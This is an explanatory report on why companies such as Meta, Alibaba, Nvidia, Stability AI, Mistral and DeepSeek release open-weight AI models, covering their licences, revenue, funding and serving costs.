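The release of Llama 4 in April 2025 went badly. Critics alleged that its training data contained the answers to tests used to rank models, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta reorganized its AI work. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. It also offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Its planned capital spending for 2026 was $115 billion to $135 billion, which crypto.news described as nearly double that of 2025. Most of that money goes on data centres that Meta would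 need for its apps anyway, so the total is not the cost of an open model, but it shows how much the cost of competing had risen since the first Llama.

The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without downloadable weights. It ran Meta's own AI assistant, and only selected partners could use it through an API. Fortune (2026) noted that this made it even more proprietary than the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which anyone could pay to use.

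Meta's explanations changed over the year. In April, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presented the model as built specifically for Meta's products, and the company said it hoped to open later versions. In August, as PYMNTS reported in *Zuckerberg's Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that open releases would resume soon now that the new laboratory was up and running, which makes the closure sound temporary. By October, Wang was describing a policy that Meta would generally not open its most powerful models "because of both safety and capabilities", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*.

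Outsiders have suggested commercial reasons for Meta's shift to a closed model. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* connects the shift with Meta's having fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Another outlet, crypto.news, points to the billions of dollars that those two companies were earning from API access, a source of revenue Meta lacked while it gave its models away. A large lead, which economic theory associates with closure, is an unlikely reason because Muse Spark scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' index of model ability, against 57 for the best models from OpenAI and Google.

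The revenue explanation gained some support in July 2026, when Meta opened its API to the public. Quartz (2026) reported that this was the first time Meta had charged businesses for access to one of its models. Muse Spark 1.1 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Zuckerberg said this was about a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models. A company that mainly wanted API profit would probably have charged more. *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that Meta can use advertising revenue to subsidize its models, whereas other laboratories have to rely on subscriptions and API margins.

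Meta also wants its customers' data. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* lists a version of the next model at 10 cents per million input tokens and 20 cents per million output tokens, provided customers let Meta train on what they send and receive. A job with three million input tokens and one million output tokens would cost $8.00 at the July price of Muse Spark 1.1 and 50 cents on the Contributor version. Meta can buy training data this way only from people who use its own service, because when someone else hosts an open model, the requests go to that host.

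### Meta's return to open weights

Meta has published weights twice since then. On August 10, 2026, it released Muse Glimmer under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The model has 30 billion parameters, or weights, and is small enough to run on a laptop. Meta made it by distillation, which means training it to imitate the answers of a larger model, Muse Spark. The same day, Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*).

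Meta released the promised weights on October 15 under the name Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. By then Meta had moved on to version 1.3 and, three days before the release, had launched a more capable closed model called Muse Wonder. The technology writer M.G. Siegler had predicted this in August. He described it as the new American way of being open, in which a company sells a model first and publishes the weights after it has been out for a while.

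Muse Spark Open has tighter licence terms than Muse Glimmer. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a new licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets many developers, though not all, use the model for free. Seven outside platforms offered access from the first day. They could sell it in competition with Meta's three-month-old API business, though Meta had newer models to offer by then.

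Patience sees the releases as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware that Meta does not control. The October release fits that reading, since Meta worked with Apple to get the model running on two linked Mac desktops and demonstrated it there with Muse Code, Meta's tool for programmers. If people adopt Muse Code because it works with a model on their own desk, the model will have brought users to Muse Code as Android brought users to Google's search engine.

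Nolan suggests other motives, including regaining momentum, reassuring investors and winning political support. In his August 10 essay, Zuckerberg argued that American open models should be the best in the world and asked Washington to remove obstacles to building them. Constantin adds the EU AI Act's exemption for open models as a motive, though Muse Spark Open's commercial terms may disqualify the model.

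Publishing a model late also has a safety benefit. In the ten weeks between the closed launch of version 1.2 and its open release, Meta could see how customers misused the model while it could still block them. Meta gave the open version extra safety training and said it met the thresholds in the company's internal framework for severe risks. Wang gave safety as a reason to keep the strongest models closed. That is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's statement on a podcast five weeks earlier that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them.

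### Alibaba's Qwen and the cloud

Alibaba has a simpler reason to give models away, because it owns one of China's largest cloud businesses. Anyone can download most of its Qwen models. Xu and colleagues point out that Alibaba also charges companies to host and run them through Alibaba Cloud Model Studio. A company that has already built its product around Qwen is a likely customer for that service.

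Developers have published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen, according to an August 2026 count by Hugging Face that Xu and colleagues cite. Lambert considers Qwen the leading family of small models that people can adapt to their own purposes, and Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi a major step down in quality.

Alibaba kept its largest models of January and September 2025, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, closed and offered them only through its own API and chat service. This resembles open-core software. A programmer can learn to use Qwen on a small free model, then pay Alibaba for the large one when a task proves too hard.

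Alibaba's cloud business has grown quickly alongside Qwen. Its accounts show cloud revenue of 118 billion yuan in the year to March 2025, up 11 percent on the year before. In the quarter to September 2025, cloud revenue was 39.8 billion yuan ($5.6 billion), up 34 percent on a year earlier, and the company said sales of AI-related products had more than doubled. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. It does not publish the cost of training Qwen.

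The acceleration fits the complement strategy but is weak evidence for it. Chinese companies were buying more computing power for AI of all kinds, including models from Alibaba's competitors, and nobody outside Alibaba can tell how many of the new customers came because of Qwen.

Alibaba's cloud division made an adjusted operating profit of about 9 percent of revenue in the September quarter. At that margin, recovering a hypothetical $500 million in Qwen model costs would take about $5.6 billion of extra sales, as much as the division sold in the whole quarter. Quarterly revenue rose by about $1.4 billion from a year earlier, or $5.7 billion at an annual rate, so Qwen would have to account for practically all of the growth. This is a harsh test, because the 9 percent margin is an average after many fixed costs, and an additional customer on servers that Alibaba has already bought brings in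 more. At a 30 percent margin, Qwen would need to account for only about three tenths of the growth, but Alibaba does not disclose its margin on additional sales.

The 150,000 derived models are not conclusive evidence either. A variant of Qwen can run on a laptop or with another host, and Amazon sells access to Qwen models on its own cloud. Alibaba's cloud is much smaller outside China than inside it, so a foreign developer who adopts Qwen will probably pay another company for computing. Alibaba's chairman told an audience in Turin in October 2026 that open source was Europe's only route to independence, Constantin reported. A European company that followed this advice might well download Qwen, but it would be unlikely to want to depend on a Chinese cloud to run it.

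### Nvidia's Nemotron and the demand for chips

Nvidia sells the chips that most developers use to train and run AI models. According to McGraw Hill, cheaper models do not necessarily hurt Nvidia, because more organizations can then afford AI, which may increase the total computing they buy. Nvidia has also campaigned for open models in Washington, including with an open letter in July 2026.

Nvidia's own family of open models is called Nemotron. Wired reported in March 2026, citing a company filing, that Nvidia planned to spend $26 billion over five years on building open-weight models. That is $5.2 billion a year, more than most AI developers can raise but a small sum for Nvidia. Its revenue was about $216 billion in the financial year to January 2026, with a gross margin of about 71 percent. At that margin, Nvidia would recover a year's spending from about $7.3 billion of additional chip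 sales, which would increase its revenue by about 3.4 percent.

Nvidia discloses far more about how it makes its models than Meta or Alibaba does, which is why it scores high on the Openness Index. When it introduced the Nemotron 3 generation in December 2025, it promised to publish the weights, training software, recipes and all the data it had the right to redistribute. It also announced three trillion tokens of new training data. Some of the data stays private because others own it.

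The difference follows from what each company sells. Meta or Alibaba would help a direct competitor by publishing a complete recipe. A start-up or government that uses Nvidia's recipe to train its own model needs thousands of chips and will probably buy them from Nvidia. The rival model then creates more demand for chips when people use it. Lambert mentions that Nvidia also benefits by learning what people who build on open models will need from its next products.

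Nvidia cannot be sure of collecting all of the gain from releasing Nemotron. Open weights can run on other companies' chips, and Meta prepared Muse Spark Open for chips from AMD, Apple and Intel as well as Nvidia's. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek's models were already creating demand for Nvidia's chips at no cost to Nvidia, and nobody can observe how many chips it would have sold without Nemotron.

### Who has a financial reason to build open models?

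Lambert's essay argues that very few companies profit from releasing advanced models openly. He writes that many companies began to take open models seriously in 2025 as a way to gain influence, and that most of this work is done as "a mission of hope, principle, or generosity". A single good open model can win a company many users and much attention without a sales force, and start-ups have raised large sums with less to show investors. But influence does not pay for the next model, and Lambert doubts that using open models to support another business can either. He names Meta's Llama as the standard example of this strategy and thinks the case for it is hard to sustain once competing costs billions of dollars.

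Lambert also thinks the weights are becoming a smaller part of what customers buy. People who pay for an AI programming tool get a model together with its software tools and a user interface. A closed developer can design all of these to fit one another, while an open model has to work with everyone's software and chips. Because the weights are worth less alone, they could be safer to give away, and Lambert sees some companies selling subscriptions to convenient tools built on their own open models. He still expects companies to become less open and sees Nvidia as the only obvious exception.

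Lambert predicts that the others will have smaller budgets and consolidate into a few developers. He advises them to stop trying to match the best closed models and instead build small models for repetitive tasks. These small models could be ten times faster and a hundred times cheaper than a leading closed model.

Alibaba is the best test of this argument because it also sells computing power. A company that runs Qwen on Alibaba's cloud pays Alibaba, just as one that buys chips to run Nemotron pays Nvidia. Alibaba therefore seems to belong on Lambert's list of companies with a financial reason to release open models. But its reason is weaker than Nvidia's, because its customers can move Qwen to another cloud far more easily than Nvidia's customers can switch to other chips, and it keeps much less profit from each sale. Alibaba kept its Max models closed, which suggests that it expected to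 earn more by selling access to them than it would gain in cloud business by giving them away. The models it does release include many of the small, adaptable ones that Lambert recommends.

Alibaba and Nvidia face another difficulty with the complement strategy, because someone else's free model serves them almost as well as their own. Microsoft benefits when customers can choose among many models on its cloud, as McGraw Hill observes, and it doesn't have to train those models. Alibaba can likewise rent out computers to run DeepSeek's models. Each seller of computing would prefer that another company pay for the training, and will pay for it only if its own share of the gain exceeds the whole cost. Nvidia's share is plausibly large enough. Alibaba may gain more from its own model than from hosting another company's, since customers who know Qwen have a reason to try the Max versions, but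 that gain comes from selling a closed model.

Meta's return to open weights, which came after Lambert wrote, only partly contradicts him. Meta became more open than it had been in April, but it had already surpassed the large model it released, and that model came with commercial terms that ordinary Llama users had never faced.

### When the parent company changes its mind

A company that depends on a larger business's open models runs the risk that the business will stop releasing them. When Meta made Muse Spark a closed model, developers who had built on Llama could keep using it, but they could no longer count on getting a better one. Sixteen months passed between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer, which is a long time in AI. *Life After Llama* records the concern among developers whose projects depended on the Llama series.

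The parent company can stop releasing open models without a visible loss in its accounts, because the benefits of a free model are spread across advertising, cloud or chip sales. A new head of AI or a disappointing model may be enough to prompt a review, and Meta had both within a few months. At Alibaba, the warning sign for users was the departure of key staff, which Lambert wrote in March 2026 had left Qwen's future uncertain.

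Nvidia's commitment looks the most secure of the three, because chip sales give it a continuing reason to release models and the cost is small beside its profits. That reason would weaken if open models increasingly ran on competitors' chips, or if other developers supplied enough good open models that Nvidia could stop paying for its own. If Nvidia stopped, its users would be better placed than Meta's, because another well-funded organization could continue the work using Nvidia's training software, recipes and much of its data, which would not be possible with Llama's weights alone.

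A change of strategy also affects safety. Meta's new caution about its strongest models cannot affect the Llama models already in circulation, and if a parent company discontinues an open series, nobody is responsible for fixing weaknesses found later. Meta has promised that its independent board, not Zuckerberg, will approve the safety criteria for new releases and review whether the company meets them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). That could stop Meta from releasing a dangerous model, but it does not oblige Meta to keep releasing useful ones. Customers can partly protect themselves by using software that lets them switch models, which McGraw Hill says is becoming easier, but that software also makes it easier for them to leave the company that gave them the free model.

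## Stability AI and Mistral: start-ups built on open models

Meta, Alibaba and Nvidia can pay for open models with profits from their other businesses. Stability AI of London and Mistral of Paris had no other business, so they had to cover the cost of training from AI sales or investors' money. Both became famous by publishing models that companies could use for free. Stability nearly ran out of money within two years, while investors valued Mistral at more than €21 billion by September 2026.

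### Stable Diffusion and its computing bills

Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, founded Stability in 2019. In August 2022 the company released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes a picture from a written description. University researchers in Munich and another start-up, Runway, had done much of the technical work, and Stability had supplied the computing power. OpenAI had a comparable model but kept it closed.

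Within days, the investment firms Coatue and Lightspeed led a $101 million funding round that valued Stability at $1 billion, according to Mathews and Garfinkle (2024) in *Inside the $1 billion love affair*. A few weeks earlier, smaller investors had valued the company at $100 million, and it was behind on its payments to Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

The release brought in very little income. Stability charged for an image-editing app built on the model and for API access, but a former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that the company gave its models away for a long time while it looked for another source of income. Mostaque replied that it would have been "weird" for a company at that stage to have a defined business strategy.

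*Instability at Stability AI*, which summarizes a Forbes investigation, reports that the company projected $11 million in revenue and $153 million in costs for 2023, including $99 million for computing. Revenue would have covered about 7 percent of costs, and the company would have lost $43 million even if computing had been free.

According to an internal forecast from October 2023, reported by Data Center Dynamics citing Forbes, Stability had underpaid its July AWS bill by $1 million and did not plan to pay the $7 million due for August. The forecast also included a 2024 plan to rent out computing power that Stability was itself leasing, which was expected to bring in $139 million, or 98 percent of revenue. Stability therefore expected only about $3 million from everything else, including its models.

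### The crisis of 2024

Coatue and Lightspeed had left Stability's boardroom by the autumn of 2023, and in October Coatue demanded that Mostaque resign and that the company look for a buyer. He held a majority of the votes and stayed until March 2024.

Reports of Stability's revenue in those months conflict. *Instability at Stability AI* reports $3 million for November 2023 and $5.4 million for February 2024. But Reuters' *Stability AI discusses sale amid cash crunch, The Information reports* gives less than $5 million for the whole first quarter of 2024, with a loss of more than $30 million and close to $100 million in unpaid bills. One source may have counted signed contracts and the other completed sales. In either case, the company was spending far more than it earned.

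New investors rescued Stability AI in June. They included Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, and Prem Akkaraju, a former head of the visual effects company Weta Digital, who became chief executive. Coatue and Lightspeed, which had invested earlier, also took part. SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI appoints new CEO and closes funding round reportedly worth $80M* (2024) cites press reports that suppliers forgave more than $100 million in debt and released Stability from $300 million in future spending commitments. Together, these concessions were worth about five times the reported $80 million in new cash.

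### Charging the larger users

The new managers promised to keep releasing open models, but they changed who could use them for free. In June 2024 Stability had released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium under terms that, the company admitted in a blog post quoted by Digital Trends, "caused some confusion and concern in the community". Stability AI's *License Update* replaced those terms in July with a simpler rule. The models became free for research, for non-commercial use, and for commercial use by anyone with yearly revenue of up to $1 million. A company above that limit has to buy an enterprise licence to use the models in commercial products or services.

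The limit applies to a company's total revenue, even if little of it comes from images. An online furniture shop with sales of $5 million has to pay if it builds Stable Diffusion into its website. Stability's limit therefore affects almost every established business, while the limit of 700 million monthly users in Meta's Llama licence affected a handful of technology companies. Hosts also need an enterprise licence, according to Stability AI's *Select a license*. The price is negotiable, and Stability sells consulting and custom model training as add-ons, much as open-core software companies sell extra features.

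Stability described the change as a return to its open-source principles, but a licence that charges only some users does not meet the usual definition of open source. Stability can't see who runs its models on private computers. The rule probably works because large companies have lawyers who check licences, while the small users who might ignore the rule don't owe anything. Older versions of Stable Diffusion remain available on their original terms.

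In December 2024 Akkaraju said that the business, by then focused on API access and licensing, had seen "triple digit growth" and had no debt. Hays (2024) reported in *Stability AI's new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing* that he would not give a revenue figure. The accounts of the British company and its subsidiaries, as summarized in Endole's *Stability Ai Ltd*, later showed 2024 turnover of £43.9 million, or about $56 million. Sacra, which researches private companies, had estimated revenue of $50 million for 2024, $8 million for 2023 and $1.5 million for 2022.

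Stability moved its ownership to an American parent company in October 2024, so the British turnover could include payments from that parent. At the end of 2024, the British group had £19.1 million in cash, up from £3.3 million, but its liabilities still exceeded its assets by £41.7 million. Akkaraju's claim to have no debt could still be true, since liabilities can include money owed to a parent company or services that customers have paid for in advance. The balance sheet also doesn't show whether Stability made a profit. Net liabilities fell by £1.9 million during the year, but forgiven bills and new investment could explain that without any profit on sales.

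By 2026 Stability had become a supplier to the entertainment industry. In August it raised $76 million from investors including the games publisher Electronic Arts and the three largest record companies, Universal, Warner and Sony, bringing the total raised under Akkaraju to $232 million (Stability AI, 2026). Electronic Arts, Universal and Warner were already developing tools with the company. Stability still releases some weights, including those of Stable Audio 3.0, a family of music models trained entirely on licensed data. Dina (2026) notes that Stability did not disclose a valuation and that its aims are narrower than they once were. The company also still faces lawsuits over the images it used for training. A British court mostly sided with Stability against the picture agency Getty Images in November 2025, but Getty is pursuing a similar case in the United States (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

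### Openness or bad management?

Openness reduced what Stability could earn, because anyone could run Stable Diffusion without paying, and many businesses did. In the Forbes investigation, as quoted by OSnews, a former employee said that Stability "may not have profited off of it" but that the broader ecosystem benefitted hugely. Midjourney, which sells subscriptions to a closed image model, has annual revenue of about $200 million by Sacra's estimate, enough to have covered all of Stability's costs in 2023.

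The comparison with Midjourney exaggerates the effect of openness, because Midjourney was also better run. It released improved versions quickly, while one former Stability employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that the London office's work changed from day to day. Stability worked on images, video, sound, language and code at once. It also gave away computing power. Slashdot's *Stability AI Reportedly Ran Out of Cash To Pay Its Bills* mentions an outside project, later cancelled, that received at least $2.5 million worth in four months. Open release also did not require Stability, which had $11 million in revenue, to sign computing contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

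Stability's revenue grew after the rescue. It was at least five times higher in 2024 than in 2023, if the British accounts are a fair guide, and people could still download the weights. So publishing the weights did not by itself keep revenue at $11 million. Stability had been letting large companies use its models for free, and it had offered them little else to buy. But the higher revenue would not have saved the old company, because $56 million would still have left a loss of $97 million against the costs projected for 2023. Stability survived because its suppliers gave up most of the money it had promised them.

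Stability AI changed its licence and its management within a few weeks, so nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed to the growth. Openness seems to explain most of the company's low revenue, and management seems to explain most of the spending, which that revenue could never have covered.

### Mistral's changing release policy

Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in 2023. They published their first models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, then became more selective about which models they released that way.

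| Model | Date | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B | September and December 2023 | Open weights, free for any use |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Closed |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Open weights for research; commercial users had to buy a licence |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | Weights not published, but business customers could have the model installed on their own computers |
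| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Open weights, free for any use |

Mistral kept publishing small models freely throughout this period. It also tried a revenue limit like Stability's with Devstral 2, a programming model released in December 2025. The licence excludes companies with revenue above $20 million a month.

The policy fits Habibi's prediction that a firm closes a model when it is well ahead of the free alternatives. When Mistral launched the first Mistral Large, it described the model as second only to GPT-4 among models available through an API, and no free model was close. By December 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba were giving away models at least as good as Mistral's best. Mistral would have struggled to sell business licences for Mistral Large 3 against them, so it lost little by making the model free.

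### Mistral's revenue and investors

Mistral announced in September 2026 that it had raised €3 billion, which it called the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. In the announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral says it operates in 20 countries and works with more than 125 large businesses, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the bank HSBC. The announcement does not include revenue or profit figures.

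The best available figure for Mistral's revenue comes from its chief executive, Arthur Mensch. He told the Financial Times in February 2026 that annualized revenue, meaning one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, had passed $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. He expected it to exceed €1 billion by the end of 2026.

| | Stability AI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | £43.9 million in 2024 (British company accounts) | Over $400 million annualized in February 2026 (chief executive, to the press) |
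| Latest funding round | $76 million, August 2026 (company) | €3 billion, September 2026 (company) |
| Valuation | Undisclosed | Over €21 billion (company) |
| Main investors | Coatue, Greycroft, Sean Parker, Electronic Arts, three record companies | Samsung, Scaleup Europe Fund, PSG Equity, ASML, Nvidia |

Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026) gives a more exact valuation of €21.3 billion. That is about 60 times Mistral's annualized revenue in February, or about 21 times if Mensch's year-end forecast is right. IBM paid ten times annual revenue for Red Hat, which was already profitable. Mistral's investors are therefore paying for future growth.

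Some of Mistral's investors also have reasons other than profit. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which co-led the round, is the European Commission's, according to *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). The state of Luxembourg and Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, also invested. A government that wants a European AI developer to exist may accept a lower return than a private fund would. Samsung, which led the round, was among the companies that failed to agree terms with Stability in 2023.

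### Why customers pay for a model they can run themselves

Mistral's announcement describes its product as "sovereign" AI, meaning that the customer controls the data, the model, the computers and the finished system. A bank that uses a closed model through an API to read its loan files has to send those files to another company's servers. That company can also raise its price, or replace the model with a version that gives different answers, so that the bank has to repeat its tests. European customers also face a political risk, because most closed models come from the United States. American authorities can demand data from American cloud companies even when the servers are in Europe, and a future American government could restrict access to the models altogether.

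When a bank runs a model on its own computers, its files stay inside the building and the model changes only when the bank decides. An army can do the same on a network with no internet connection.

To use an open model without Mistral, the bank would have to choose the chips, connect the model to its records, fine-tune it on its own documents, test it and keep it secure. Most banks don't employ people who have done this. Developers in Mozilla's survey complained of similar difficulties. Mistral sells help with this work. Its Forge service trains custom models, its engineers install them, and its Studio software lets a customer build and test programs that use them. A regulated company also wants a supplier it can hold to a contract if the system fails.

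In one of these contracts, the French shipping company CMA CGM agreed in 2025 to pay Mistral €100 million over five years, or €20 million a year. If Mistral's 125 large customers accounted for all of its revenue at February's pace, they would each pay an average of about $3 million a year.

Suppose a customer pays $3 million a year under such a contract and costs Mistral $2 million in engineers and computing. That leaves $1 million a year towards the cost of a model. The hypothetical $500 million model from the earlier examples would need 500 such customers to pay for itself within a year, four times as many as Mistral has. The income can outlast the model, though, because a customer who has connected a Mistral model to its records will probably keep the contract when the next model arrives. But every new contract needs more engineers, whereas a developer that sells tokens can sell more without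 hiring anyone.

Rivals can also do this work. Any consulting firm can install Mistral's free models, or Qwen, and charge less because it has no training costs to recover. Mistral promises that its customers are "never locked in", which attracts buyers but also makes it easier for them to leave. Revenue from private installation has already fallen at Z.ai, a Chinese developer.

When a customer installs a model privately, the secrecy it pays for also prevents the developer from watching for misuse. Mistral at least knows who its customers are and can bind them by contract. Stability does not know who downloaded Stable Diffusion or what they make with it. It can filter requests sent to its own API, but anyone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave the filter out.

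### Does Mistral earn its money from open models?

Mistral has three kinds of income that do not depend on publishing weights. It sells access to and licences for models that it withholds from free commercial use, it sells its engineers' time, and it rents out computing power. The rental business is growing. In early 2026 Mistral announced a €1.2 billion investment in data centres in Sweden and borrowed $830 million to equip another one near Paris with Nvidia chips. The data centres let it serve customers who want computing power in Europe but don't want to own the machines. They also expose Mistral to the danger that ruined Stability, because it must repay the loans whether or not customers come. But Mistral has far more revenue than Stability had, and it can rent the same chips to companies that use other developers' models.

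Mistral does not publish a breakdown of its income from these activities, so outsiders cannot tell what share depends on the demand for control. The share is probably large, since the customers Mistral names are mostly banks, manufacturers and other big companies with secrets to protect, and its announcement to investors is almost entirely about control.

The timing of Mistral's growth suggests that the models it withheld mattered too. Annualized revenue rose from $20 million to over $400 million between early 2025 and early 2026, and for most of that year its best models were not free for commercial use. Mistral Large 3 came out only in the last weeks, too late to account for much of the increase. Until then, a customer that wanted to run the best model on its own computers had to pay for the model as well as the installation.

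The free models still helped to win those customers. Mistral was a few months old and almost unknown when it published Mistral 7B, and engineers at large companies could try the model without asking for a budget. Some of their employers later signed contracts, though no public figures show how many. Since December 2025 Mistral has given away a large model that it would once have sold, so its 2026 revenue will be better evidence of whether customers pay for the service or for the weights. If Mensch's forecast of €1 billion proves right, customers probably value the service more than the weights.

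## DeepSeek: publishing the design and charging low prices

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, gives away more than Mistral and has less to sell. It has published the weights of large models for anyone to use commercially, along with detailed descriptions of how it builds and serves them. Until August 2026, its API was also among the cheapest in the industry. DeepSeek has no cloud or advertising business to fund the models, and nearly all of its revenue comes from the API. If publishing a model's design eliminates the profit on it, DeepSeek's accounts should show this.

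### What DeepSeek published

| Date | Release | What other developers could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | V2 weights and report | How to shrink the memory a model needs for long texts |
| December 2024 | V3 weights and report | How to train a very large model on a modest number of chips |
| January 2025 | R1 weights and report | How to train a model to reason by rewarding answers that software can check |
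| February–March 2025 | Infrastructure code and an overview of the serving system | How to run such models cheaply |
| April 2026 | V4 preview weights and report | How to handle texts of a million tokens at low cost |

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. It later put V3 under the same licence, as participants noted in the Open Source Initiative forum thread *DeepSeek-R1*.

The infrastructure releases went furthest beyond ordinary practice. DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025) lists code for fast calculation on Nvidia chips, moving data between chips, scheduling a training run and storing its data. DeepSeek described these as parts of its own online service and gave an idealistic reason for publishing them: "every line shared becomes collective momentum that accelerates the journey."

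DeepSeek did not release its training data or its complete inference engine, the software that runs its service. In April 2025, it said the engine was too closely tied to its internal systems to be useful elsewhere. It offered to contribute parts of the engine to existing open projects instead.

### Designs that cut the cost of each token

A conventional model uses all of its parameters for every token. DeepSeek's models divide most of theirs into many small blocks called experts. For each token, a component called a router scores the experts, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the latest generation, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them, or about 3 percent, for each token. The computing needed for a token depends mainly on the number of parameters used, so V4-Pro needs far less than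 its size suggests. Other developers invented this design, called "mixture of experts", but DeepSeek showed that it worked well with much smaller and more numerous experts.

The saving depends on heavy traffic. All 1.6 trillion parameters have to be held in chip memory, and the chip holding an expert is used inefficiently unless many requests need that expert at once. DeepSeek spreads the experts over many machines and pools its users' requests to keep the chips busy. A host with little traffic can copy the design and still pay more per token.

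Another group of designs reduces the computing and memory needed for long texts. As a model processes text, it stores a record of each token so that it doesn't have to process the text again. In a long document, these records fill the chip's memory, and the model has to read them for every new token. V2 stored them in compressed form. V4 also merges the records of neighbouring tokens, and some of its layers use only the most relevant ones. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much computing per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 percent as much memory for the records.

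DeepSeek also saves these records on disk. When a customer sends the same instructions or document again, DeepSeek reuses the records and charges much less for that "cached" input.

### How rivals reused the designs

Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, followed V3's overall design, including its compressed records, but used more experts. In early 2026, Z.ai built its GLM-5 model with DeepSeek's method of consulting only the relevant records. Chip makers also benefited. When DeepSeek released an experimental version of V3.2, the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon had it running on their chips the same day, according to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.

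DeepSeek borrowed in return when it trained V4 with Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights that an independent researcher developed and Moonshot adapted to large models. This kind of exchange is closer to Habibi's theory than the fine-tuning of Llama was, because DeepSeek can use a rival's published method when it trains its next model.

Someone who downloads V4's weights gets one model, but a developer who learns from DeepSeek's published methods how to train such a model cheaply can build others, with whatever safeguards it chooses. DeepSeek has no contract with such developers and can't see what they are training.

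### What the $6 million training cost left out

DeepSeek's report on V3 put the training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That is about 57 days on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used. According to The News' *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential*, the low figure helped cause a sell-off in technology shares in January 2025, because investors began to doubt that American companies needed to spend so much.

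The figure covered only the final training run. DeepSeek said in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the design, methods and data. It also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. The fixed cost in the break-even rule has to include all of these, since a developer can't reach the final run without them.

DeepSeek lost 935 million yuan in 2025, according to *DeepSeek被曝冲刺5000亿元估值！年化营收达67亿* (江, 2026), a summary of reporting by The Information. Its revenue that year was about 50 million yuan, so its total costs were close to 1 billion yuan, or about $137 million. That is some 25 times the sum that alarmed investors, though it includes the cost of serving users and developing later models.

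### One day of serving costs and theoretical revenue

In March 2025 DeepSeek published the costs of its service for one day. According to a translation of the post, *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), its models took in 608 billion tokens, of which 342 billion were cached, and produced 168 billion. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives the R1 prices that DeepSeek used to calculate the revenue from these tokens.

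| Tokens | Billions in one day | R1 price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| New input | 266 | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total was $562,027, and rounding explains the difference. It put the cost at $87,072, the rent for about 1,814 chips over 24 hours at $2 per chip per hour. The theoretical profit was therefore $474,955, which is 545 percent of the cost and a gross margin of 84.5 percent. Serving a million tokens cost about 11 cents, and the average R1 price was 72 cents.

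DeepSeek said its actual revenue was much lower because it charged less for V3 than for R1, gave discounts at night and made its website and app free. Lower prices explain only part of the gap. Even if DeepSeek had sold every token at the cheapest night rate it then offered, that day's traffic would have brought in about $140,000, or $51 million over a year. Its 2025 revenue was about $7 million. If traffic stayed at the same level, customers paid for no more than about one token in seven.

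On these figures, serving users cost DeepSeek about $32 million a year, more than four times what it earned. The 545 percent figure was a fair estimate of the profit on a paying customer, but DeepSeek had few paying customers.

The margin on paying customers seems to have lasted. According to The Information's figures, as 江 summarizes them, the API business had a gross margin of 82.9 percent in the first seven months of 2026, higher than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Nobody outside the company has audited this number, and it probably leaves out the cost of the free app. Still, a margin this wide is surprising for a developer whose models any host can sell. DeepSeek could keep it while charging low prices because its own serving costs were even lower.

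### The hedge fund and the new investors

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng founded to trade shares by computer. The fund had already bought thousands of Nvidia chips for its own research, and it paid for DeepSeek's early work. Until 2026 the company had no outside investors to press it for a profit.

In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan. Liang put in roughly 20 billion yuan of his own money, the internet company Tencent about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). Jiang (2026) explains in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang kept control of the company by leading the round himself. Liang repeatedly told investors that his aim was artificial general intelligence.

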